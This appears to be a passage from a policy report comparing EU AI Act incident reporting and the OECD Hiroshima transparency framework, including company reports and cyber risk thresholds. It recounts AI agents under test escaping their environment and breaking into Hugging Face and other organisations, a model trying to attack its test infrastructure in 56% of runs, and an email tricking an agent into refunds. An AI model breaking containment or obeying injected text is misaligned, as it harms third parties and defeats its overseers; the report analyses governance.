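Some work on a common approach to incidents has begun, but it concerns a different part of the Act. In connection with draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission said it wants its incident rules to align with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, have their own reporting duty under Article 73. The OECD's incident framework is separate from the Hiroshima reporting framework.

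### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

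The most relevant sentence in the Hiroshima Code, in Action 1, calls for testing in secure environments. The breach suggests that the test environment was not secure enough. Under Action 4, OpenAI should have shared what it learned about security risks and unintended capabilities with other developers and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. It could have chosen which authority to tell and when. Action 2 adds little, because the monitoring it describes takes place after deployment.

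If Commitment 9 applied, the breach most likely fell into the five-day category. As a signatory, OpenAI would have had to send the AI Office a first report by 25 July, five days after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible. If it had filed on that day and the incident remained unresolved, an update would have been due by 22 August. The final report would have been due within 60 days of OpenAI fixing the causes and repairing the harm as far as possible.

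Neither code would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face that the agents had broken into its systems. Under the EU procedure, OpenAI would have listed Hugging Face in its report to the regulator. Other laws, such as data protection laws, might require a company to inform the victim of an attack.

Whether Commitment 9 applied at all depends on how it treats a model still in testing. There is good support for applying it:

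- Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the chapter's preamble includes development before release in that lifecycle.
- Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as the copy by SpringLex (2024) shows.
- The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 can begin before release, so the legislators did not intend all the rules to wait for a launch.

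The main argument against applying the Act's duties to unreleased models comes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If that exclusion applies, the developer of an unreleased model arguably has no duties for it yet. Article 55 also mentions development in its clause on risks but not in its clause on reporting incidents. The EU Code is not meant to create new obligations, so it cannot easily override the Act on this point.

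Much therefore depends on which model the agents were using. If it was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion would not help OpenAI, even if the company was testing a special version, because the EU Code's glossary treats versions with different tools or fewer safeguards as versions of the same model. If the model was entirely new, OpenAI would have a much stronger case that the law did not require a report, although its signature would still be a reason to file one.

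Legal commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported under the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says that OpenAI may have gone beyond what the Act required. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were still disputing the Act's reach.

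Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, had both told them about the incidents before making them public. In the remarks quoted by The Indian Express, the officials did not say whether these briefings met the requirements for a first report. Hennis wrote in September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report.

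The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July for missing the 25 July deadline, because its enforcement powers only took effect on 2 August. It is less clear whether it could have fined the company for a report still missing in August, since the company would arguably have remained in breach.

The AI Office later decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to a 14 October Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In the quoted remarks, Virkkunen spoke only of requests in general, and Euronews linked them to the two incidents.

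## What have companies reported under the Hiroshima Process?

Companies in the Hiroshima Process answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers without checking whether they are accurate. Most of what a company writes about risk under the EU Code, by contrast, goes to the AI Office in confidence. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had posted 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 using version 1 of the questionnaire and 35 using version 2.0.

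### How reporting works

The Hiroshima Code is for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, but those that only deploy them can report too. The word "advanced" excludes very little. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A spam filter that learns from examples would fit this definition.

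The rule on location is stricter. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group that did not clearly meet this test, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Their governments support the process, but their companies cannot report. (Three of the 13 are EU member states, whose position is uncertain because the EU itself adheres to the Recommendation.)

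Version 1 had 39 questions, grouped into seven themes:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and information security;
3. publishing information on advanced AI systems;
4. governance within the organisation and handling of incidents;
5. labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
6. research and investment in safety;
7. benefits for people and the world.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. Before publishing a report, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible place, that it has answered all the questions and that the links in the report work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, so if a company wrote that it tests every model for cyber risks, they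 would not check whether it does.

Organisations that commit to the Hiroshima Code and complete the questionnaire appear on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand", with their names and logos. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses the annual deadline, gives inaccurate information or has "acted in a manner that is not in line with its submission". Removal is the nearest thing to a penalty in the Hiroshima Process, but the rules do not explain how anyone would establish such a mismatch. OpenAI's second report went online in October 2026, less than three months after its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Such an incident would justify checking whether the company had described its practices accurately, though it does not prove that the description was wrong.

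The OECD publishes reports in full, so it tells organisations to leave out anything confidential, proprietary or otherwise sensitive. A developer can tell the AI Office in a Model Report which attacks still get past its safeguards, but publishing this in an OECD report would be reckless. The OECD also says that a listing does not certify compliance with the Hiroshima Code and that a report does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

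### The first 25 reports

Sources give different totals for the first round because the reports arrived over ten months. MGOIT, a tiny Romanian firm, submitted the first on 15 February 2025. CAIDP's figure of 17 matches the number submitted by 18 April. Fujitsu and Rakuten followed within days, bringing the total to 19 when the OECD announced the first results. TELUS Digital brought it to 20 in May, and Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA brought it to 24 by late November. Infosys, an Indian IT company, submitted the 25th on 29 December. Bogen and colleagues studied 24 reports because they finished collecting before then.

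Of those 24, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Five of the American organisations (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) are among the leading developers of large models or the cloud companies that offer them. The Japanese organisations were mainly telecommunications and electronics companies.

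Japan's large share is unsurprising, since its government had started the process and promoted it. The absence of some companies that had helped design the questionnaire is more notable. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that contributed, including Meta and Mistral AI. Fewer than half had reported by the time of the Brookings study, and neither Meta nor Mistral had done so.

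The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and half of them had 17 pages or fewer. Microsoft's was the longest, according to the appendix to Bogen and colleagues' study. Anthropic's had 10 pages, and Fayston Preparatory School's had 14. Length is a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital's report was the second longest, at 43 pages, but the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

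### The OECD's reading of the reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025. Later OECD pages describe the paper as covering all 25 reports, but five of those reports did not exist when it was written. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings.

The findings most relevant to severe risks concern developers of highly capable models, which reported setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. The larger technology firms also paid more attention to systemic risks and had more advanced evaluation methods, while other organisations tended to look at the risks of particular applications. Many organisations of both kinds reported red-teaming and using AI tools to help test their systems.

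Security practices varied less. Organisations described penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, real-time monitoring and encryption. Many released products in stages and filtered training data or the model's output. Only a few were looking at security problems that might come with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work.

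Companies with consumer products published model or system cards, while those that sell to other businesses mostly put information about their systems in contracts. The public therefore learns less about the second group's systems, even if those companies' customers are well informed. Organisations commonly had contact with universities and governments, but their contact with civil society was less developed.

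Organisations were weakest at labelling AI-generated content. Most told users about AI through their policies or the design of their products. Only larger firms were trying out watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar tools, and few people were using them. Action 7 of the Hiroshima Code calls for such tools where technically feasible, so the first reports showed a gap between the code and common practice.

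This is useful as a description of what companies say they do. In its press release, the OECD (2025) went further and announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports alone cannot support that claim, because they are the companies' unverified accounts. The summary also mostly uses words such as "many" and "most", so it is hard to tell whether a practice was nearly universal or only fairly common.

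Several participants valued the reporting exercise because it required their legal, technical and management staff to agree on who was responsible for what before they could answer. Organisations gain this benefit even if nobody reads the report, which may help explain why they took part without a legal duty to do so.

### The Brookings study

Bogen and colleagues examined the reports more critically in January 2026. Their study was a joint project of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CDT, the digital rights group that had objected to the third draft of the EU Code. They read the 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed civil society representatives, staff at major developers and deployers, and people who had designed the framework.

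The survey is the least reliable part. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so people interested in AI governance were more likely to see it. Even in this group, about half had heard of the reporting framework without knowing it in detail. Businesses in general were probably less aware of it.

The reading of the reports produced firmer results. The 24 organisations had not all reported on the same thing:

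| Choice the organisation made | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Described practices across the company | 13 |
| Combined company-wide policies with details of particular models | 10 |
| Focused mainly on particular models | 1 |
| Wrote mainly as a developer | 8 |
| Wrote mainly as a deployer | 6 |
| Mixed the two roles or took another approach | 10 |

Only one organisation focused its report mainly on particular models, although the EU's Model Reports and the transparency reports in Action 3 of the Hiroshima Code both deal with individual products. In a company-wide report, a company can explain who approves releases, but it is less likely to explain why it approved a particular model.

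Part of the vagueness came from the questions. Many were phrased as "Does your organization do X?", which invites a "yes" followed by a general description of policy. On privacy, for example, companies generally said they had policies, but gave few details of how they hide personal data in training material or stop a model from revealing it. Most did not clearly distinguish what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. They also described red-teaming and safety tests without giving error rates or benchmark results.

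The largest developers were not always the most informative. Some wrote at length about their governance but relied on documents they had published themselves and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Others gave short answers with links. About a third of all the reports linked extensively to outside sources, and some organisations gave links instead of answers. A company can change a linked page at any time, so the evidence for its 2025 report may be gone when someone compares that report with a later one.

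Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may prefer to manage their transparency through their own documents. That may be true of some. Another, simpler reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on their models, and copying those into a questionnaire would add little. The researchers still want companies to include the information in the reports, even if they paste it in, because a fixed text records what a company claimed at a given time.

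Smaller organisations that build on someone else's model may not know what data went into it, so they cannot answer questions about training. Small developers often described their testing in detail but said little about governance, perhaps because they had few formal structures to describe. Some used the report partly to advertise their expertise in compliance. Telecommunications and IT companies fitted AI into their existing procedures for managing business risk and said little about the risks of the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

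The researchers recommended questions suited to each organisation's role, a mix of structured and open questions, examples of good answers and more numbers. They also wanted organisations to disclose whether anyone independent had audited their reports and, if so, who the auditors were and what they found. To encourage participation, governments and large buyers could take good reports into account when awarding contracts.

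Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports and donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers moved to Amazon's cloud business before publication. The study is fairly critical of large developers, so there is little sign that these ties softened it.

### The dispute over scoring

Ema and colleagues, who work at three Japanese universities, interviewed staff who had written the reports at 11 of the first 19 organisations. The interviews took place in April and May 2025 and usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers also approached the remaining eight organisations, including Anthropic, but could not arrange interviews. Interviewees spoke for themselves, not for their companies, and the researchers did not attribute remarks to them by name.

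Some writers wrote their reports for the G7 and the OECD, and others for regulators, business customers, the general public or their own colleagues. This explains some of the differences in the reports' length and detail. An engineer at a business customer wants to know how the company tests a model, while a student looking for a job may only want to know that the company takes ethics seriously. Several writers were also unsure what a question meant, how much detail to give, or whether to answer for one model or the whole company.

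In June 2025, the researchers met in Tokyo with most of the interviewees, along with officials and academics. They presented a sample ranking and criteria for evaluating the reports. Some participants objected strongly. The OECD recorded the same objection in its own summary, explaining that a ranking could penalise honesty and deter organisations from taking part.

The objection has some force. A company that admits it has no process for monitoring incidents might score worse than one that describes a process it hardly uses, and nobody checks either claim. Because the scheme is voluntary, the honest company could stop reporting. Ema and colleagues accepted much of this. They warned that superficial scores would lead companies to improve their scores instead of their transparency. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.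 They concluded that reports should earn credit for openness and that audits might belong in a separate scheme.

But most of the people who objected would have received scores themselves. Bogen and colleagues observed that companies may resist comparison if it would expose weaknesses, and that companies that report early do little for their reputation if outsiders cannot tell good practice from bad. The reports are public, so anyone can score them without the companies' agreement.

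A single overall score for each company would probably have been misleading in 2025, because it would have compared a company-wide policy with an account of one model. Narrower comparisons, such as which companies use outside testers or publish their incident procedures, are easier to defend. The first questionnaire made even these difficult, because readers had to find the answers in pages of free text.

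### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD piloted a new version with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers under France's presidency. By then 25 organisations had reported, a total that Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called modest for a G7-backed initiative.

Version 2.0 keeps the seven themes but changes how organisations answer. The main changes, as the OECD (2026) and its later posts describe them, are:

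- **Questions by role.** Model developers, application developers and deployers can concentrate on the questions most relevant to them. A hospital that uses a chatbot should no longer have to write "not applicable" under questions about training data.
- **Tick-boxes with free text.** For several questions, organisations tick the practices they follow and then describe them. Readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and read how each one carries it out.
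- **Agents.** The OECD added questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser and limited supervision.
- **Easier entry for small firms.** The form is simpler and more structured, and organisations can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

Several of these changes match what Bogen and colleagues recommended and what participants told the OECD. They should solve some of the first round's problems, above all the uncertainty about which role to write from. A drawback of tick-boxes is that ticking one takes less effort than describing a practice, so the free text is important. If a company ticks "red-teaming" and then writes two general sentences, a reader can at least see how little detail supports the tick.

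Bogen and colleagues had also wanted numerical results and the disclosure of independent audits, but the OECD's list of main changes includes neither. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that reporting frameworks should include questions about which risks a company faces and which measures address them.

IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) carried the OECD's launch statement, which also presented the new version as extending the framework "beyond large model developers" to other developers and deployers. Deployers had been able to report since 2025, but the OECD was now actively seeking reports from them.

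### What organisations reported about agents

The OECD has begun publishing results from the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. Its *Inside AI risk management* (23 November) introduced the new reports and set 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for a fuller analysis. At the launch, the OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next review, so late reporters have had more than four extra months.

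The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* followed on 1 December with the first detailed figures. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have a few agents for internal research, while others include agents in thousands of product releases. Uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

Of these 26 organisations, 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Sixteen describe how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime. Only eight (31%) describe assessing the whole system, meaning the model, its tools, the data and memory it can use, the other systems it connects to, the work it supports and its wider surroundings.

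The last figure is the most important. Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. The model may pass every safety test on its own, but if the shop also lets the agent issue refunds and read the customer database, a dishonest customer might write an email that tricks it into sending money or revealing someone else's address. The danger comes from combining the model with this access, so testing the model alone would miss it.

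The Hiroshima Code covers whole systems, so this kind of assessment is close to what it calls for, but fewer than a third of the organisations with agents describe one. The Hugging Face breach shows why the assessment needs to include what an agent can access.

These figures may miss organisations that assess their whole system but did not mention it, especially if the question did not clearly call for that detail. OECD staff had to decide which descriptions counted, and another reader might arrive at seven or ten. But nobody has verified the practices behind the 20 positive answers. With only 26 organisations, counting one more or one fewer changes a percentage by almost four points.

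An organisation's size does not seem to determine whether it looks beyond the model. One organisation that does so has fewer than ten employees. It checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach, and what the product could do without human action. A small firm with a few agents can do this fairly easily, but it is much harder for a company with thousands of product releases.

### Pledges and actual reports

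When the OECD launched version 2.0, it announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. By the end of November, about 20 of the 55 on its published list had done so. Amazon, Mistral AI, Capgemini, SoftBank and Zalando were among those that had not. They still had until the January cut-off, and the OECD accepts reports after that date. Some organisations that were not on the list, including Anthropic and NTT, also reported.

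The annual reporting rule has had little effect so far. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round have reported again under version 2.0. The other nine, which include Amazon, AI21 Labs and Preferred Networks, had not reported for more than a year by the end of November. The OECD could remove them from the brand listing, but their 2025 reports were still in its public table.

Even the organisations that submitted a second report were mostly late by the OECD's standard. The first 19 had submitted their initial reports by 23 April 2025, and none submitted a second before June 2026. The OECD was partly responsible, because it was replacing the questionnaire when their second reports came due, a year after the first. Requiring answers to questions it was about to drop would have made little sense.

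Participation by the best-known developers of large models has changed less than total participation. The table compares their reports with their position under the EU Code.

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 | Signed the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Yes |
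| Meta | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Safety and Security chapter only |

The OECD's table leaves out the name of one American organisation in the 2026 reports. The 2025 part has the same gap where Google's report should be, so both entries are very probably Google's.

All the developers covered here that have reported under version 2.0 have also signed the EU Code. Meta has done neither, although it helped design the questionnaire. This suggests that leading developers that haven't signed the EU Code are not yet taking part in the Hiroshima Process either, even though they might have found a voluntary scheme with no European law behind it easier to accept. No Chinese developer appears in the OECD's table.

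### Where the growth has come from

Version 2.0 of the reporting form drew 35 reports in about six months, while version 1 drew 25 in almost eleven. Much of the increase came from France, which had no reports in 2025 and ten by the end of November 2026, the most of any country. The French presidency and the launch event in Paris probably contributed more to this than the design of the form did, much as Japan's government had helped to bring in Japanese companies the year before. If so, participation may depend on which country is promoting the process at the time.

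The 19 organisations that reported for the first time under version 2.0 are also different in kind from the earlier ones. Cohere is the only well-known developer of large language models among them. The others include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris; Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers; and Criteo, an advertising company.

Many of these organisations can say little about frontier risk because they don't develop the models that pose it. RATP, for example, cannot test whether someone else's model would help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The separate questions for deployers make this easier to handle, but they also mean a growing share of the reports will not cover the first entries on the G7's list of risks.

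The change is an improvement for some purposes. Deployers decide which tools an agent may use and who supervises it, and their customers previously had few ways to learn about those decisions. A small firm's report may be the only public account of how it manages AI, whereas OpenAI's adds relatively little to what the company publishes elsewhere. Other small firms can also learn more from an organisation like themselves than from one with hundreds of safety staff.

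The number of reports is a poor measure of progress on the risks that led the G7 to write a code for the most advanced systems. Fewer than ten companies build most of these systems, and their participation has barely grown. Cohere has joined, but Amazon has not yet returned. The OECD's percentages can hide this because they give a preparatory school and Anthropic equal weight. If many careful deployers join, the share of reporting organisations with good practices could rise without any frontier developer changing anything.

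The OECD could avoid this problem by publishing separate figures for model developers, application developers and deployers in its 2027 analysis. Version 2.0 already distinguishes these roles. Because there are so few frontier developers, the OECD could also describe what each one reported, which would be more informative than a percentage.

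## Can risk assessments made under the two frameworks be compared?

Readers of the published documents can compare some of what companies say about managing risk, but they can't tell whose models are more dangerous. The AI Office is better placed to judge because it receives the EU Model Reports, though it still has to interpret reports from developers that run different tests and set different limits.

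Two risk assessments are comparable if someone who reads both can tell which model or developer poses more risk. This requires meeting seven conditions, which the table applies to the reports on the OECD's website and to the Model Reports that signatories give the AI Office.

| What a comparison needs | OECD reports | EU Model Reports |
|---|---|---|
| The same risk | Each organisation defines its own categories | Four risks that every developer must assess, with its own scenarios |
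| The same object | Usually the whole organisation | One model |
| The same stage of development | No fixed stage | Release, followed by updates |
| Similar test effort | No standard | Minimum standards, but different tasks, tools and numbers of attempts |
| A common measure or threshold | None | None, since each developer sets its own tiers |
| A check by someone else | None on the substance | External evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office |
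| Access for the reader | Full | Full for the AI Office, a summary at most for the public |

The OECD reports do well only on access. The Model Reports do much better on the first three points, but the public can't read them.

### The same risk, object and stage

Version 1 of the OECD's questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, opens with the question of how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, so organisations start from different categories. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI sorts risks into types such as compliance, security and reputation, and considers their likely impact on users, the public and OpenAI itself. A high rating under such a system could refer to a lawsuit or to a cyberattack on a hospital.

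Signatories of the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter all have to assess the same four risks, which makes their assessments easier to compare. But they write their own scenarios. For cyber offence, one developer might test whether its model helps a criminal gang attack a hospital, and another whether its model helps an intelligence service shut down a power grid. Even if the second model were little use to the intelligence service, it could still be very useful to the gang.

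Assessments differ even more in what they cover. Of the first 24 organisations to report through the OECD, only one wrote mainly about particular models. A company-wide report can cover a research prototype, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and an internal tool, which carry very different risks.

A model's name may not be enough to identify what a developer tested, because the same model can be run with or without safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment. OpenAI ran these tests without its cyber safeguards and warns that the figure does not describe normal use. Another developer might test its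 model with every safeguard on and report a rate close to zero, but the difference between the two rates would show little about which company's product was safer.

The reports also cover different periods. According to the OECD's table, Anthropic's latest report covers the second quarter of 2026, while those of Microsoft, Cohere and OpenAI cover the third. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classified as having "Critical" cyber capabilities. A reader who compared OpenAI's report with Anthropic's could mistake a change in the technology for a difference between the companies. The EU rules avoid part of this problem by requiring a full assessment before each release.

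### How test effort changes the result

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that it succeeds at least once is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Two developers could test the same model on the same task and accurately report success rates of 5% and 64%, if the first gave the model one attempt and the second gave it 20 and counted any success. With 100 attempts, the figure would be more than 99%. These figures assume that each attempt is independent and has a 5% chance of success.

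Which figure is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone looking for a flaw in software on their own computer can keep trying unnoticed and will know when an attempt has worked, so the 64% is closer to the real danger. The 5% is more informative for an attack on a well-guarded network, where the first failure may alert the defenders.

Even if developers stated how many attempts they allowed, converting one kind of figure into the other can give badly wrong results. The success rates in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the model's launch, show this. They are for SRE-Bench, a set of tasks in which a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The last column below applies the formula to the first-attempt rates.

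| Model | First attempt | Within four attempts | Within four, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

For Sol, the formula is wrong by more than 27 percentage points. It assumes that every task is equally hard and every attempt is independent. Sol probably solved some tasks easily and had almost no chance on others, so more attempts helped much less than the formula predicts. A model's performance over four attempts therefore has to be measured directly.

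The choice of which figure to publish can also reverse a ranking. A rival model that solved 60% of these tasks on its first attempt would outperform Sol on first attempts, but it would look worse if its developer published the 60% and OpenAI published only the 68.7%.

The effort developers put into a test includes more than the number of attempts. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a common test of hacking ability, the model has to break into a system to find a piece of hidden text. Developers adapt the model for the exercise, give it hacking tools and write special instructions, all of which can raise its score. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, these methods have no standard form, which makes it difficult to compare results between companies. Results from more elaborate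 tests on simulated networks are also difficult to compare, and these tests may lack human defenders.

The age of a test also matters, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write programs that exploit known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a version using 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to noze's figures, Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 11.5%.

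The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so the leak doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop. But a regulator that received the first result from one company and the second from another would have good reason to think the first company's model was far more dangerous, even if the models were identical.

The EU chapter only reduces these differences. Its evaluation standards rule out careless tests but let developers choose the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts.

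### Six companies' limits on cyber risk

The Frontier Model Forum also compiled the cyber thresholds that six of its members had published by January 2026. The thresholds come from the companies' own safety frameworks, which may differ from the documents they send to the AI Office. Several mention "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Company | Threshold, in brief |
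|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected company network automatically; exploits critical zero-day flaws before defenders can fix them; or causes widespread economic damage through fraud |
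| Microsoft (highest of four levels) | Meaningfully helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or enables experts to attack well-protected targets in new ways |
| OpenAI (higher of two levels) | Finds and exploits zero-day flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |

The forum sees a consensus forming around two dangers: models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks on their own. That is a fair reading of the general direction, but it would not help much in comparing risk assessments, because the thresholds that address these dangers are set at very different levels.

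Microsoft and OpenAI both call their highest risk level "critical", but they define it differently. A model that helped an amateur exploit major flaws could reach Microsoft's critical level. To reach OpenAI's, it would also have to find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. The same model could therefore be "critical" at Microsoft and "high" at OpenAI. If Microsoft reported more critical models, the reason might be its stricter standard rather than greater risk.

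Nearly all the companies also rely on terms that have no shared definition, such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. The forum, which represents these companies, acknowledges that they have to use their own judgement here, and that this may make it harder to establish comparable benchmarks. It also found little agreement on what counts as good security practice, which some companies refer to when describing a well-protected target.

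The tests the companies cite overlap very little. The forum lists nine public benchmarks from its members' reports, and only two appear under more than one company. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix software bugs and so measures hacking only indirectly. Microsoft's one entry appears under no other company. The list is incomplete, but it shows that a reader could seldom compare two companies' scores on the same test.

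A shared template could have brought companies' thresholds closer together. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests advanced models, released one that anyone may copy, for developers writing a Framework under the EU Code. One version includes sample wording for an unacceptable cyber tier, describing a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. But METR told developers that the Code did not prescribe this wording and that they could adapt it. Companies with long-established thresholds had little reason to replace them.

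### What the AI Office can compare

The AI Office can avoid some of these problems because it sees the evidence behind a developer's conclusions. Suppose two companies each report that their model is below the company's own second cyber tier. The public might learn only that both risks are acceptable. The AI Office can compare the tasks, scores and sample outputs, and notice that one model solved twice as many difficult tasks as the other. If the companies used different numbers of attempts, it can ask for the missing results.

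Officials can also read the reasons each company gives for its risk limit. If one developer treats a certain level of hacking ability in a model as unacceptable and another doesn't, officials can ask the second to explain why. This would compare the companies' tolerance for risk, which may be as important as comparing their models.

The AI Office can't make all assessments comparable just by asking companies for more information. Two companies that tested their models on different tasks can't convert their existing results to a common score, and a risk estimate in words is hard to compare with one in numbers. The reports will also arrive months apart, and attackers' tools and defenders' methods may change in between. The most reliable method would be to run the same tests on both models with the same tools and number of attempts. The Commission is building test environments that could make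 this possible, if it has enough staff to use them.

The public would not automatically benefit, because the Act's confidentiality rules would probably prevent the AI Office from publishing a ranking with the evidence behind it. The Office could still publish general findings, such as how much developers' cyber tiers differ, without revealing how to get around anyone's safeguards.

### Developers that use both frameworks

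Even a rough comparison across the two frameworks is possible for only a few companies. By the end of November 2026, six developers had published a report through the OECD and appeared on the European Commission's list of full signatories to the EU Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (if the unnamed entries in the OECD's table are its own), Microsoft and OpenAI. The other 15 full signatories had not reported through the OECD, and about 38 of the 44 reporting organisations had not signed the Code.

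### One example: OpenAI and cyber offence

OpenAI has published enough about cyber risk to show how the documents differ. In its first report through the OECD, from April 2025, OpenAI lists the ability to assist with cyberattacks among the risks to public safety. It says it tests models for cyber capabilities before deployment and works with government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom. For GPT-4o, an earlier model, it used more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages.

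These figures describe the testers rather than their findings. In its answers on identifying and managing risk, OpenAI gives no cyber score and does not say how many tasks or attempts its tests involve, referring readers to its system cards for details. The answers show that OpenAI looks for cyber risk and has a process for dealing with it, but not how large the risk is.

The public summary of its EU Framework is more specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's framework under a Californian law, covers risks of severe harm. These include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It has three tiers for cyber offence:

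- **Tier 1:** the model offers no more than public sources do, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack.
- **Tier 2:** the model gives small organisations substantial help, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.
- **Tier 3:** the model can find and exploit zero-day flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

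OpenAI says it fixed in advance which test results would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, but the public version does not include them. It also gives no figure for the safety margin. Instead, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI also says it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm. Those estimates would be the closest thing to a measure of risk, but the public version omits them too.

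The gap is larger for harmful manipulation. The EU chapter requires tiers for all four specified risks, but OpenAI's public framework has none for manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release. The full Framework may contain more, but outsiders can't compare any limit OpenAI sets on manipulation with anyone else's.

OpenAI's account of Astra also differs because it covers a single model and includes results. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical after benchmarks and work by experts. The experts found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer. It could also use flaws in an operating system to take full control of the machine.

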